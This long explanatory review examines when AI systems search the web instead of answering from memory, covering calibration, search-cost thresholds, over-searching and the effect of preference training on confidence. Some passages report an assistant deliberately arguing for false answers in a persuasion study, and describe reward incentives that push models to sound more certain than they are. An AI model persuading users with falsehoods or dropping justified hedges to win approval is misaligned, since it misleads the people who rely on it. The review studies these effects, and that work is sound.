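A skip counts against the model if it abstains or answers wrongly. A right answer also counts against it if another language model, acting as a judge, finds that the stated reason doesn't match the reference explanation. All other outcomes count as zero. The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the common-knowledge questions:

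KIS = (right without searching, with a sound reason − searched or abstained) / common-knowledge questions

The table below also gives both scores without the judge's ratings of the reasons.

| | NAS | NAS without judge | KIS | KIS without judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mistral Small | −0.51 | −0.38 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
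| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Mistral Small's NAS without the judge is the share of its searches that led to right answers (19.9%) minus the share of questions on which it skipped the search and then abstained or answered wrongly (57.6%). If abstentions counted as zero, the score would be about +0.09. Its very low score therefore mostly reflects a failure to search, not frequent wrong answers.

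The judge also accounts for most of the gap between the KIS values and 1. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings. The scores without the judge are better measures of whether the models avoided unneeded searches.

About 58% of the news questions contained an explicit time cue, such as "2025", "November" or "recent". Only one of the 200 common-knowledge questions did. The next table shows how often the models searched on news questions with and without such a cue.

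| | With a time cue | Without a time cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

Cue words can't be the only thing that prompts GPT-5 mini to search, since it searched on 82% of the news questions without them but on only 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Unfamiliar names or unusually specific details may also have prompted it. The news questions with and without cue words may differ in other ways, because the researchers sorted existing questions instead of testing each question both ways. They also chose the list of cue words after the test.

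Kale's study and Pathirage and Srijomkwan's news study tested the same version of GPT-5 mini. The model skipped the search on 12.5% of Kale's changed facts and 8.5% of the news questions. When it skipped, it got none of Kale's questions right, but it got 11 of the 17 skipped news questions right and gave false answers to two. The news test offered four possible answers and a chance to abstain, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of an outdated memory.

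Many of the news answers were also easy to guess. Without a search tool, the models often abstained, but when they answered they were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. For example, the right answer to a question about when Monster Beverage's share price reached its highest point in the past year was 18 November 2025, the latest date offered. An open-ended version of the test would probably produce more false answers for the same number of skipped searches.

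Some questions also referred to "the article" without identifying it, so no search could answer them, and some reference answers were wrong. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no person reviewed the full set.

The instructions also differed between products. All except GPT-5 mini were instructed to search only for current information or for obscure facts they didn't know. Grok's instructions also included an irrelevant sentence about invoices. The search restriction may have contributed to Mistral Small's skips, although Grok received it too and still searched on 90% of the news questions.

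The data for Claude 3.5 Haiku are the most doubtful of the four. Its software recorded 124 searches on the news questions, but the model abstained after 79 of them. In 31 of those cases, its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that the search results never reached the step that produced the final answer. The model also seems, from its replies, to have treated November 2025 as the future.

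### Today's date

A model with no date in its prompt has to assume one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared two estimates of the year a model assumes, one from asking it directly and one from its use of verb tenses. For models trained to follow instructions, both estimates fell within one year of the cutoff of the data used in the later stages of training.

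A model that assumes the current year is earlier than it is will underestimate how long its information has had to go out of date. Correcting this assumption may be harder than it looks. Extra training easily changed the year models gave when asked, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched the new target in only one of eight models.

Many systems give the model the date without showing it to the user. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that the chat templates for Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which turn a conversation into the text the model receives, insert the date automatically. Companies that host models may add it too. Through one such company's service, Qwen3 gave the date as 10 July 2026, even though the researchers had given it no internet access and left the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) empty. A test of search decisions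 may therefore include the date even when it appears not to.

A model that is given the current time may still not use it. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied information a model looked up earlier in the same conversation, not facts from its training. Suppose an assistant checks a share price in the morning and the user asks about it again in the afternoon. The old price is still in the conversation, so the assistant can repeat it without checking whether it has changed.

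The researchers built 1,864 conversations, each with three versions that differed in how much time passed before the final question. People judged whether the assistant should call a tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which the judges clearly agreed. They scored each of 18 models by averaging how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they didn't, so guessing would score 50%.

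Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. For most models, the timestamps increased tool calls both when people wanted the model to make one and when they didn't. Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces included a timestamp.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time made little difference. Detailed examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Training several smaller models on the human judgements raised their scores a lot. These results suggest developers can't rely on the date alone to prompt a fresh search, although a model might treat an old search result differently from a fact it learned in training.

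No one appears to have published a test of whether the larger models of 2026 search for facts that have changed. The closest evidence is *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), which tested 67 models on a reform that cut the number of Vietnam's provinces from 63 to 34 on 1 July 2025. The models had no search tool, so the results cover only their answers, not whether they would have searched.

One type of question was which province an old address was in. For example, Hòa Hiệp commune used to be in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City. At least 20 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, knew about the reorganisation, meaning they gave the new province for at least half of 80 such addresses when the question mentioned the reorganisation.

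Without that hint, 14 of the 20 models named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to the same questions. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, answering 41 of 80 correctly. Adding a phrase such as "as of" and a recent month raised some models' accuracy to 100%. These models had learned the new fact but still usually answered from the older one. They could therefore confidently give an outdated answer even about a change from before their training cutoff.

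The old address may have caused some of these errors because it included the name of the old province, so Phan and Nguyen also tested 80 addresses without a province. With step-by-step reasoning turned off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province on 68% to 100% of the questions. Most models did better when the date was in the question itself, but chat templates and hosting companies usually put it in or above the system prompt.

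## The cost of a false answer against the cost of a search

A system that searched on every question would never skip a search out of overconfidence. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm a false answer does, how much a search costs, and how often the model is right after searching.

Let p be the chance that the closed-book answer is right, and q the chance that the answer is right after a search. L is the loss from a false answer and c is the cost of a search, both in the same units, such as cents. If the model answers from memory, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it searches, the expected loss is (1 − q)L + c. Searching is cheaper when

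(1 − q)L + c < (1 − p)L

which rearranges to

p < q − c/L

The right-hand side is the best search threshold. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) gives an equivalent rule, which is to search if the expected improvement in the answer is worth more than the search costs. The table shows the threshold when q is 0.85 and a search costs 1 cent.

| Loss from a false answer | c/L | Search threshold |
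|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.001 | 0.849 |
| $1 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 10 cents | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 5 cents | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 2 cents | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 cent | 1.00 | never search |

The threshold barely moves between error costs of $1 and $10, so a developer doesn't need a precise figure for the harm of a serious error. When errors cost little, the threshold drops quickly. The rule assumes the model must answer. A model that can abstain has a third option, and the cost of abstaining depends on how easily the user can find the answer elsewhere.

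### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a false answer costs $1, so the system skips the search when the model's confidence is above the threshold of 0.84. The model gives 100 closed-book answers with 90% confidence, but only 60 of them are right. The system skips all 100 searches and gives 40 false answers, where searching would have left 15. This saves $1 on searches but adds 25 errors, which cost $25.

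Inaccurate confidence does harm only when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) proves this for a general class of decisions whose costs change linearly with the probability. If the model had stated 75% confidence in the same 100 answers, it would still have been overconfident by 15 points, but the system would have searched for all of them. Developers therefore need confidence to be accurate mainly near the threshold.

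Underconfidence is usually cheaper than overconfidence. Suppose the model gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence, and 95 of them are right. The system searches on all 100. If the search results don't mislead the model, its underconfidence costs at most $1.

That "if" matters, because q differs between questions. A model that already has the right answer will usually keep it after searching. Let h be the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer and d the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

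q = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h

With h = 0.7 and d = 0.05, q is 0.85 for the answers that were right 60% of the time, as in the first example, and about 0.94 for the answers that were right 95% of the time. Searching on the second group would cost $1 and add about one error, for a total of about $2.25. This is still far less than the overconfident skips cost.

Substituting this formula for q into the rule gives a new threshold:

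p < (h − c/L) / (h + d)

This threshold is 0.92 when a false answer costs $1. A system using it would have searched when the model was 90% confident in its answer, and so avoided the extra errors. Using one average value of q for every question can therefore set the threshold too low, because the average understates how well a model does with search on questions it probably already knows.

### What a search buys on fixed facts

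The prices for c come from a second test by Kale, who also tested how models handle changed facts. He gave GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 783 questions about fixed facts from before both models' training cutoffs, such as who was president of the Constituent Assembly of India between June 1947 and December 1948. Each model answered every question once with search turned off and once with up to two searches available, and stated its confidence from 0 to 1 each time.

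| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, search off | 52.3% | 41.4% |
| Right, search available | 84.6% | 74.7% |
| Searches per question | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Total cost of searches | $8.44 | $7.38 |
| Reported cost per corrected answer | 3.4 cents | 2.2 cents |
| ECE, search off | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| ECE, search available | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Both companies charged $10 per 1,000 searches, or 1 cent each. On questions like these, offering search is worthwhile if a false answer costs more than about 3 cents. Kale left out the cost of the extra text that a model reads and writes when it searches, so the real figure is somewhat higher.

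The difference between the two models in cost per corrected answer is doubtful. At 2.2 cents each, searching would have corrected about 335 of Claude's answers, but Kale's breakdown of outcomes lists only 246, which raises the cost to 3 cents each. The same calculation gives 2.9 cents for GPT-5-mini.

A bigger problem is that the breakdown's figures for GPT-5-mini conflict with the model's overall accuracy. The breakdown covers only the questions on which a model searched. GPT-5-mini searched on 681 questions, and it got 243 of those right when search was turned off. Its overall accuracy of 52.3% means about 410 right answers, so the other 167 would have to come from the remaining 102 questions, which is impossible.

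Claude's numbers are possible but strange. On the 176 questions where it didn't search, they imply about 80 right answers with search off and 121 with search available, although it read no search results in either case. These counts are not a sound basis for calculating an error rate among skipped searches.

Kale concludes that search makes the models systematically overconfident. The higher ECE indicates worse calibration, but overconfidence can't fully explain it for GPT-5-mini. The model answered 84.6% of the questions correctly, so stating 100% confidence every time would have made it overconfident by only 15 points. An ECE of 0.27 means that it was also underconfident in some of its answers, or that Kale calculated accuracy and ECE from different sets of answers.

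Kale also simulated a search threshold, using the closed-book answer when the model's stated confidence reached the threshold and the answer from the run with search otherwise. He repeated this for a range of thresholds and compared the results with searching on randomly chosen questions and with an oracle, an ideal rule that searches only when a search will correct an error.

Using the models' confidence to choose which questions to search on beat choosing at random, and accuracy peaked well before the system searched on every question. The oracle did better still, so the models' confidence only partly matched their need for a search. The simulation uses the same runs as the inconsistent counts, so its exact results are uncertain. Choosing the best threshold after seeing the answers also makes the method look better than it is.

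### When skipping is the better choice

In the example with 100 overconfident answers, searching raises accuracy from 60% to 85%. At 1 cent per search, it is worthwhile only if a false answer costs more than c/(q − p) = 1/0.25 = 4 cents. If someone asks out of idle curiosity and will forget the answer in a minute, a false answer may cost less than that, in which case the model is right to skip the search even though it is badly overconfident.

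Waiting can cost more than the search itself. If a search takes ten seconds and the user values their time at $18 an hour, the wait costs 5 cents. That raises c from 1 cent to 6 cents and the break-even loss from 4 cents to 24 cents. Someone using a voice assistant while cooking might reasonably prefer a quick answer that is sometimes wrong.

Searching also uses many tokens, even when it adds few right answers. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) gave a DeepSeek model 400 questions that require combining facts. Letting it search raised its accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6%, but also raised the average number of tokens from 1,069 to 6,829. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the extra tokens cost about 0.58 cents per question. Searching added only about 4 right answers per 100 questions, so each additional right answer cost about 14 cents. This is several times as much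 as in Kale's test, because the model could already answer more of the questions without searching.

A system could run fewer searches by searching only where it helps, but those questions are difficult to identify. On a larger set of 1,632 questions, Ning and colleagues found that search raised the chance of a right answer by about 6 percentage points on average. The gain varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Their predictors, fitted to earlier results, explained less than 2% of that variation. The predictors could identify which questions were hard, but not which ones a search would help with. Wu, Lee and colleagues found a similar difference between predicting whether a question needs a search and predicting whether a search will help.

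Even checking whether to search uses tokens. Ning and colleagues tested a rule that had the model answer twice from memory and search only if the two answers disagreed. The answers agreed on 65% of the questions. Compared with always searching, the rule saved 3,451 tokens per question, but the two trial answers used 2,210, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

If a right answer is worth 20 cents, the rule saved about 0.12 cents per question and lost about 0.37 cents in right answers.

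If q is no higher than p, a search isn't worthwhile, even if it takes no time or money. In tests by Ni and colleagues, q was on average no higher than p for ChatGPT with a poor keyword retriever. Better retrieval makes such losses less likely, but searching can also do harm when a question has no answer.

### When a search replaces an abstention

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured this harm in *Over-Searching in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, the published version of *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one. Some unanswerable questions asked about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), and some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"). Others left out necessary information ("What is the capital of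 Georgia?" could mean the country or the American state).

They tested nine models with and without search. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable questions, it lowered the share of correct abstentions from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The 24.0% and 12.8% changes that Xie and colleagues highlight are relative to the starting values, not percentage points.)

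One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the drop in abstentions. With search, its rate of correct abstentions fell from 61% to 28%. The average for the other eight fell only from about 53% to 50%, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by about 13 points. For most of these models, searching helped much more than it hurt, unless nearly all the questions they received were unanswerable.

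Some failures are mild compared with inventing a winner for the 2030 World Cup. A model that answers "Tbilisi" when asked for the capital of Georgia has failed to ask which Georgia the user meant, but many users will have meant the country.

Search results seem to make a model more likely to answer an unanswerable question, because documents rarely mention that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions, and only 13% to 22% indicated that the question was unanswerable. When a model retrieved only such documents, it correctly abstained about 90% of the time or more, compared with less than 20% when it retrieved only documents that seemed to support an answer.

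Searching can make a model worse at recognising unanswerable questions, but a prompt can undo some of this harm. Telling six of the models that abstaining was acceptable raised correct abstentions from 50% to 60% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 1.5 points.

Most of the benefit came from the first few searches. Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make per question. Its overall accuracy, counting correct abstentions, was 57.4% with no searches, 59.9% with one and 60.9% with up to three, then levelled off and was 60.1% with up to 19. The threshold rule also applies to each later search, with p as the chance of being right given the evidence already found.

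Even where models searched too much, the waste per question was small. Six models averaged 0.62 searches on questions they got right, when 0.36 would have been enough. At 1 cent a search, that wastes about a quarter of a cent per right answer.

Xie and colleagues' cost measure understates the cost of a search. It counts each search as 500 output tokens, but at the prices they cite ($5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens), a search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens.

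### One threshold, different search rates

A developer who knows p, q, L and c can calculate the threshold. In practice, the system has to use the model's stated confidence in place of p, and the same stated confidence can correspond to different values of p in different models.

Sah and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on 3,000 questions from six test sets. They used models from three companies through an intermediary service, which identified them as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model first gave a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the software retrieved up to five passages and asked the model again. The researchers had set each model's threshold before the test, using separate questions.

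| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 85% | 88% | 66% |
| Exact match with the reference answer | 36% | 38% | 23% |
| Chosen threshold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Questions searched | 98.5% | 62.8% | 75.9% |
| Simulated search rate at threshold 1.0 | 99.2% | 62.6% | 99.9% |

At the same threshold of 1.0, the system searched on nearly every question for GPT-5.5 but skipped the search on more than a third for Gemini. These two models had the highest average confidence, but the results differed because Gemini often stated complete certainty and GPT-5.5 rarely did. Claude would have searched almost every time at that threshold.

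The confidence figures are far above the exact-match rates for all three models, though exact matching probably exaggerates the gaps.

Gemini's high confidence lowered the system's score on Natural Questions. The system searched for 45% of the questions and scored 0.37, compared with 0.42 when it always searched. (The score measures word overlap with the reference answer, and 1 is a perfect match.) The system already searched whenever Gemini's confidence was below 100%, so raising the threshold could not have helped, and the only remaining option was to search every time.

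On average across all the models and test sets, though, using confidence to decide when to search scored 0.483, slightly better than the 0.467 for always searching. Never searching scored 0.401. Searching on the same number of randomly chosen questions scored 0.459, so the models' confidence gave some indication of where a search would help.

The advantage was uneven. Only three of the 18 combinations of model and test set showed a statistically significant difference from always searching, and one of those was Gemini's loss on Natural Questions.

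The method also used 28% more tokens than always searching, despite retrieving 20% fewer passages, because it first generated a provisional answer and a confidence estimate for every question. A developer who mainly wants to cut costs might do better to search every time, unless each search is expensive.

Tuning a threshold separately for each model corrects for differences in how models state their confidence, but not for differences in the stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a related problem, deciding when a model should ask the user for more information. Its method compares the expected benefit of each question with the effort it demands of the user, so the certainty required depends on the decision. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives on tasks ranging from guessing games to medical diagnosis. A search system could use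 the same approach if it could estimate how much a search would help, which Ning and colleagues found so hard.

### Whether users catch the errors

A false answer does less harm if the user notices it and looks elsewhere, so L should be lower if users reliably catch confident errors. The evidence suggests that they often don't.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked students questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with one group and always for the wrong answer with another. Some experiments also had a mixed group. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student's original answer.

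In one experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant argued for the wrong answer, and the table shows how often students accepted it.

| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the right answers after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

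Without feedback, students trusted an assistant that had always been wrong about as much as one that had always been right (38% versus 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant). In another experiment without feedback, students were unsure about the fifth question and accepted the assistant's answer about 90% of the time, regardless of its record.

Students were better at spotting errors when they knew something about the question. In their first conversation, on a question they felt very confident about, those who disagreed with the assistant accepted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, they accepted right and wrong answers at rates that did not differ significantly. People usually ask a search assistant about things they don't know, so their own knowledge will often do little to help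 them notice a wrong answer.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary overconfident skip. Jones and colleagues told the assistant to persuade the students and allowed it to give false information. They also didn't let the students look anything up, which a real user can do. In the experiment shown in the table, students accepted the assistant's answer 17% of the time when it gave no argument, compared with 42% after a conversation. A short false answer from a search assistant is more like an answer without an argument, but the 17% comes from questions on which students were already confident of the right answer.

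Confident wording can also encourage people to rely on an answer. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with the start of a model's response. Participants relied on strongly worded responses between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. The study multiplied these rates by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, and estimated that people would accept a false answer about 7% to 12% of the time when GPT-4o used such wording.

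Trust helps when a chatbot is right, but in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check a chatbot's answers, participants with more trust in chatbots were less accurate on questions the chatbot answered wrongly. Those who reported more familiarity were also less accurate on these questions, which suggests that feeling familiar with something is a poor guide to whether you need to check. Participants who knew more about chatbots did better.

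People can doubt right answers more than wrong ones. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants asked more follow-up questions, spent more time and felt less confident when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. The right answers may have seemed less intuitive. Inconsistent explanations also lowered participants' confidence but didn't reliably change their accuracy.

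None of these studies compared answers given with and without a search. Seeing whether an answer lists sources might help users decide what to check.

Even fairly alert users would hardly change the threshold for serious errors. If users caught half of the false answers at no cost, the average loss from a $1 error would fall to 50 cents, but the threshold would drop only from 0.84 to 0.83. For a 5-cent error, the same catch rate would lower the threshold from 0.65 to 0.45.

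## How preference training may make skipping worse

People's readiness to accept confident answers may also affect how confident models become, because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements. Preference training adjusts a model to give more of the answers that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. It could lead to more overconfident skips in four steps:

1. People prefer answers that sound confident.
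2. A reward model, which learns to predict people's choices, gives confident answers higher scores.
3. A chatbot trained to earn high scores becomes more confident than it is accurate.
4. Its confidence rises above the search threshold on questions it would get wrong, so it doesn't search.

Researchers have tested the first three steps, but the fourth is an inference.

### How people respond to confident wording

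Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries such as Palau. Participants saw only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the capital up. They relied on strongly worded openings nearly 90% of the time, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly as often as on claims of certainty.

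A model can therefore gain people's trust just by leaving out expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that nine models from 2023 expressed certainty or doubt in at most about 5% of their answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions.

People who rely less on a doubtful answer don't necessarily like it less, since looking it up is sensible. But Zhou and colleagues also examined the human judgements used in preference training and found a bias against answers that express uncertainty. This bias could have a similar effect to a preference for emphatic certainty, because a model that never hedges avoids the penalty.

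Hedging can make people less likely to accept a model's answer, even when the hedge is warranted. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2026 user study, people accepted 59% of an AI's wrong answers when it didn't hedge them and 34% when it did. Accepting fewer wrong answers is good for users, but a model trained to have its answers accepted would learn to drop the hedge. When the AI hedged some right answers by mistake, acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%, although this difference was not statistically significant.

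People who check the facts before judging should have the opposite effect, since they can prefer "I'm not sure" to a confident falsehood. The first step of the argument is therefore most plausible for obscure questions, which take the most work to check.

### What a reward model learns

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it produces a single score for an answer instead of the next word. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen by a person and one rejected. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

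Loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If people tend to reject hedged answers, the reward model can reduce its loss by giving hedged answers lower scores, whether or not the hedges were justified.

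Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot:

1. The chatbot writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The process repeats with new answers.

Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses no separate reward model. It trains the chatbot directly on the preferred and rejected answers while limiting how far the chatbot moves from a fixed reference model (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

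Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models rate answers higher simply for expressing confidence. They took prompts that each had a better and a worse answer, added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, and attached random confidence scores to the answers. In one test, they compared two copies of the same answer, one scored from 7 to 10 for confidence and the other from 0 to 3.

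The reward models consistently preferred the copy of an answer with the higher confidence score, even when that answer was the worse of its pair. When the researchers gave the better answer a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the scores. A model trained with DPO, which can also score answers, had the same bias.

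The test shows that the bias exists but not where it came from. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely includes explicit confidence scores, so these models probably didn't learn the bias from people choosing "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2". They may have generalised from people's dislike of hedging. They may also have treated a high number at the end of an answer as a sign of quality, like a good mark on an essay.

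### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues also compared two publicly available models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, with their versions from before preference training. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores. The earlier versions had already learned from example answers to follow instructions, so this is a fairly direct comparison of models with and without preference training.

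The researchers then trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with different rewards. Ordinary PPO generally made the models more accurate but worse calibrated, so the researchers tried two corrections.

The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on answers with random confidence scores. It learns to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one. The other, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

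Adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with its confidence statement removed, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 3.

| | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer (r = 5) | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Poor answer (r = 1) | −0.6 | 2.6 |

High confidence now increases the reward only when the answer scores above average. A poor answer gets more reward if the model expresses low confidence, though still less than a good answer.

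Both corrections gave lower calibration error than ordinary PPO on six question sets, with similar or better accuracy. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error (ECE) on school-level mathematics problems by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points.

The researchers ran PPO with the same confidence prompts but the original reward model, to check whether the models had improved just because they practised stating their confidence. Calibration was worse than with either correction, which is good evidence that the bias in the reward causes some of the overconfidence.

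Neither correction uses known correct answers, though. A persuasive falsehood that scores above average still gets a higher reward when the model states it confidently. That could matter for rare facts, since a reward model may also be unable to identify who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*.

### Comparing base models with chatbots

More recent models show a similar change in calibration, although its cause is less clear from the evidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with their instruction-tuned versions. They used four-option questions from MMLU, a 57-subject test, and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the four options. They ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, which labels each speaker's text.

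| ECE | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and the chat template added another 2.7, for a total of 15.8. Accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, so tuning added knowledge or made more of it usable, but the models' probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were right. The total increase in ECE was 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 36 for Gemma 3 4B, and in each family the larger model ended up better calibrated.

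These figures don't isolate the effect of preference training. Instruction tuning usually includes training on example answers and preference training, and sometimes practice on problems with checkable solutions. Any of these could have caused the increase. Leng and colleagues' comparison is better evidence about preference training, even though their models are older.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer when it appears to be the model's own. They showed each model a question and a possible answer, with the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was right. Average confidence was 18 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn when models gave a percentage, and 27 points higher when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

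This suggests a remedy that needs no retraining, which is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. Doing so lowered the ECE by an average of 18 points when models gave their confidence as percentages and 26 points when they used phrases. For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE fell by only about 2 points in either format.

The benefit for a search system may be smaller. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and making a model more doubtful would tend to improve its score. A search system would ask mainly about the answer the model had chosen, which on MMLU is usually right. Extra doubt about those answers could cause unneeded searches. The remedy also requires a provisional answer, so it suits software that asks for an answer and a confidence score before deciding whether to search, but not a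 model that decides for itself before it has written an answer.

It is hard to tell whether the largest current models have the same problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined developers' reports on nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. OpenAI's much earlier GPT-4 report did, and it described how preference training affected the model. Overconfidence isn't inevitable, however. Claude Opus 4.6, a finished commercial model, was underconfident in every category of ConfidenceBench.

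### When "I don't know" scores zero

Models may also learn to guess because of how developers score them, even if nobody prefers confident wording. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

A model with a 20% chance of guessing the right answer has an expected score of 0.2 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing scores higher whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so training on this score never favors abstaining.

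Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so abstaining is now much better.

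The argument is about incentives, not measurements of particular models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Vempala calls the work entirely theoretical.

A search tool changes the result. Suppose the same model would be right 70% of the time after a search, and searching costs nothing.

| Expected score | Answer from memory | Say "I don't know" | Search, then answer |
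|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong answers cost 3 points | −2.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers encourages a model to guess when it has no search tool. When it has one, the same scoring encourages it to search, as long as searching carries no penalty and makes a right answer even slightly more likely.

With the penalty, searching and then always answering scores slightly below abstaining. But a model can also search and still say "I don't know" if the results don't answer the question. If it could tell perfectly which searches had worked, it would score 0.7 this way, better than any option in the second row.

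Whether this kind of scoring causes overconfident skips may depend on whether the model could search during training. If developers train a model to answer closed-book questions and add the search tool later, it may keep guessing. This is a plausible explanation for some skips, but none of these studies tests it.

### Rewards for right answers, and charges for searches

Models trained with a search tool and rewarded only for right answers do tend to search a lot. Search-R1, which Lin and colleagues found searching on every question in their test, had this kind of reward. In *MTA-Agent* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about images, reinforcement learning raised the share of questions with a web search from 72% to 99%. (Reinforcement learning is the general name for training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely.)

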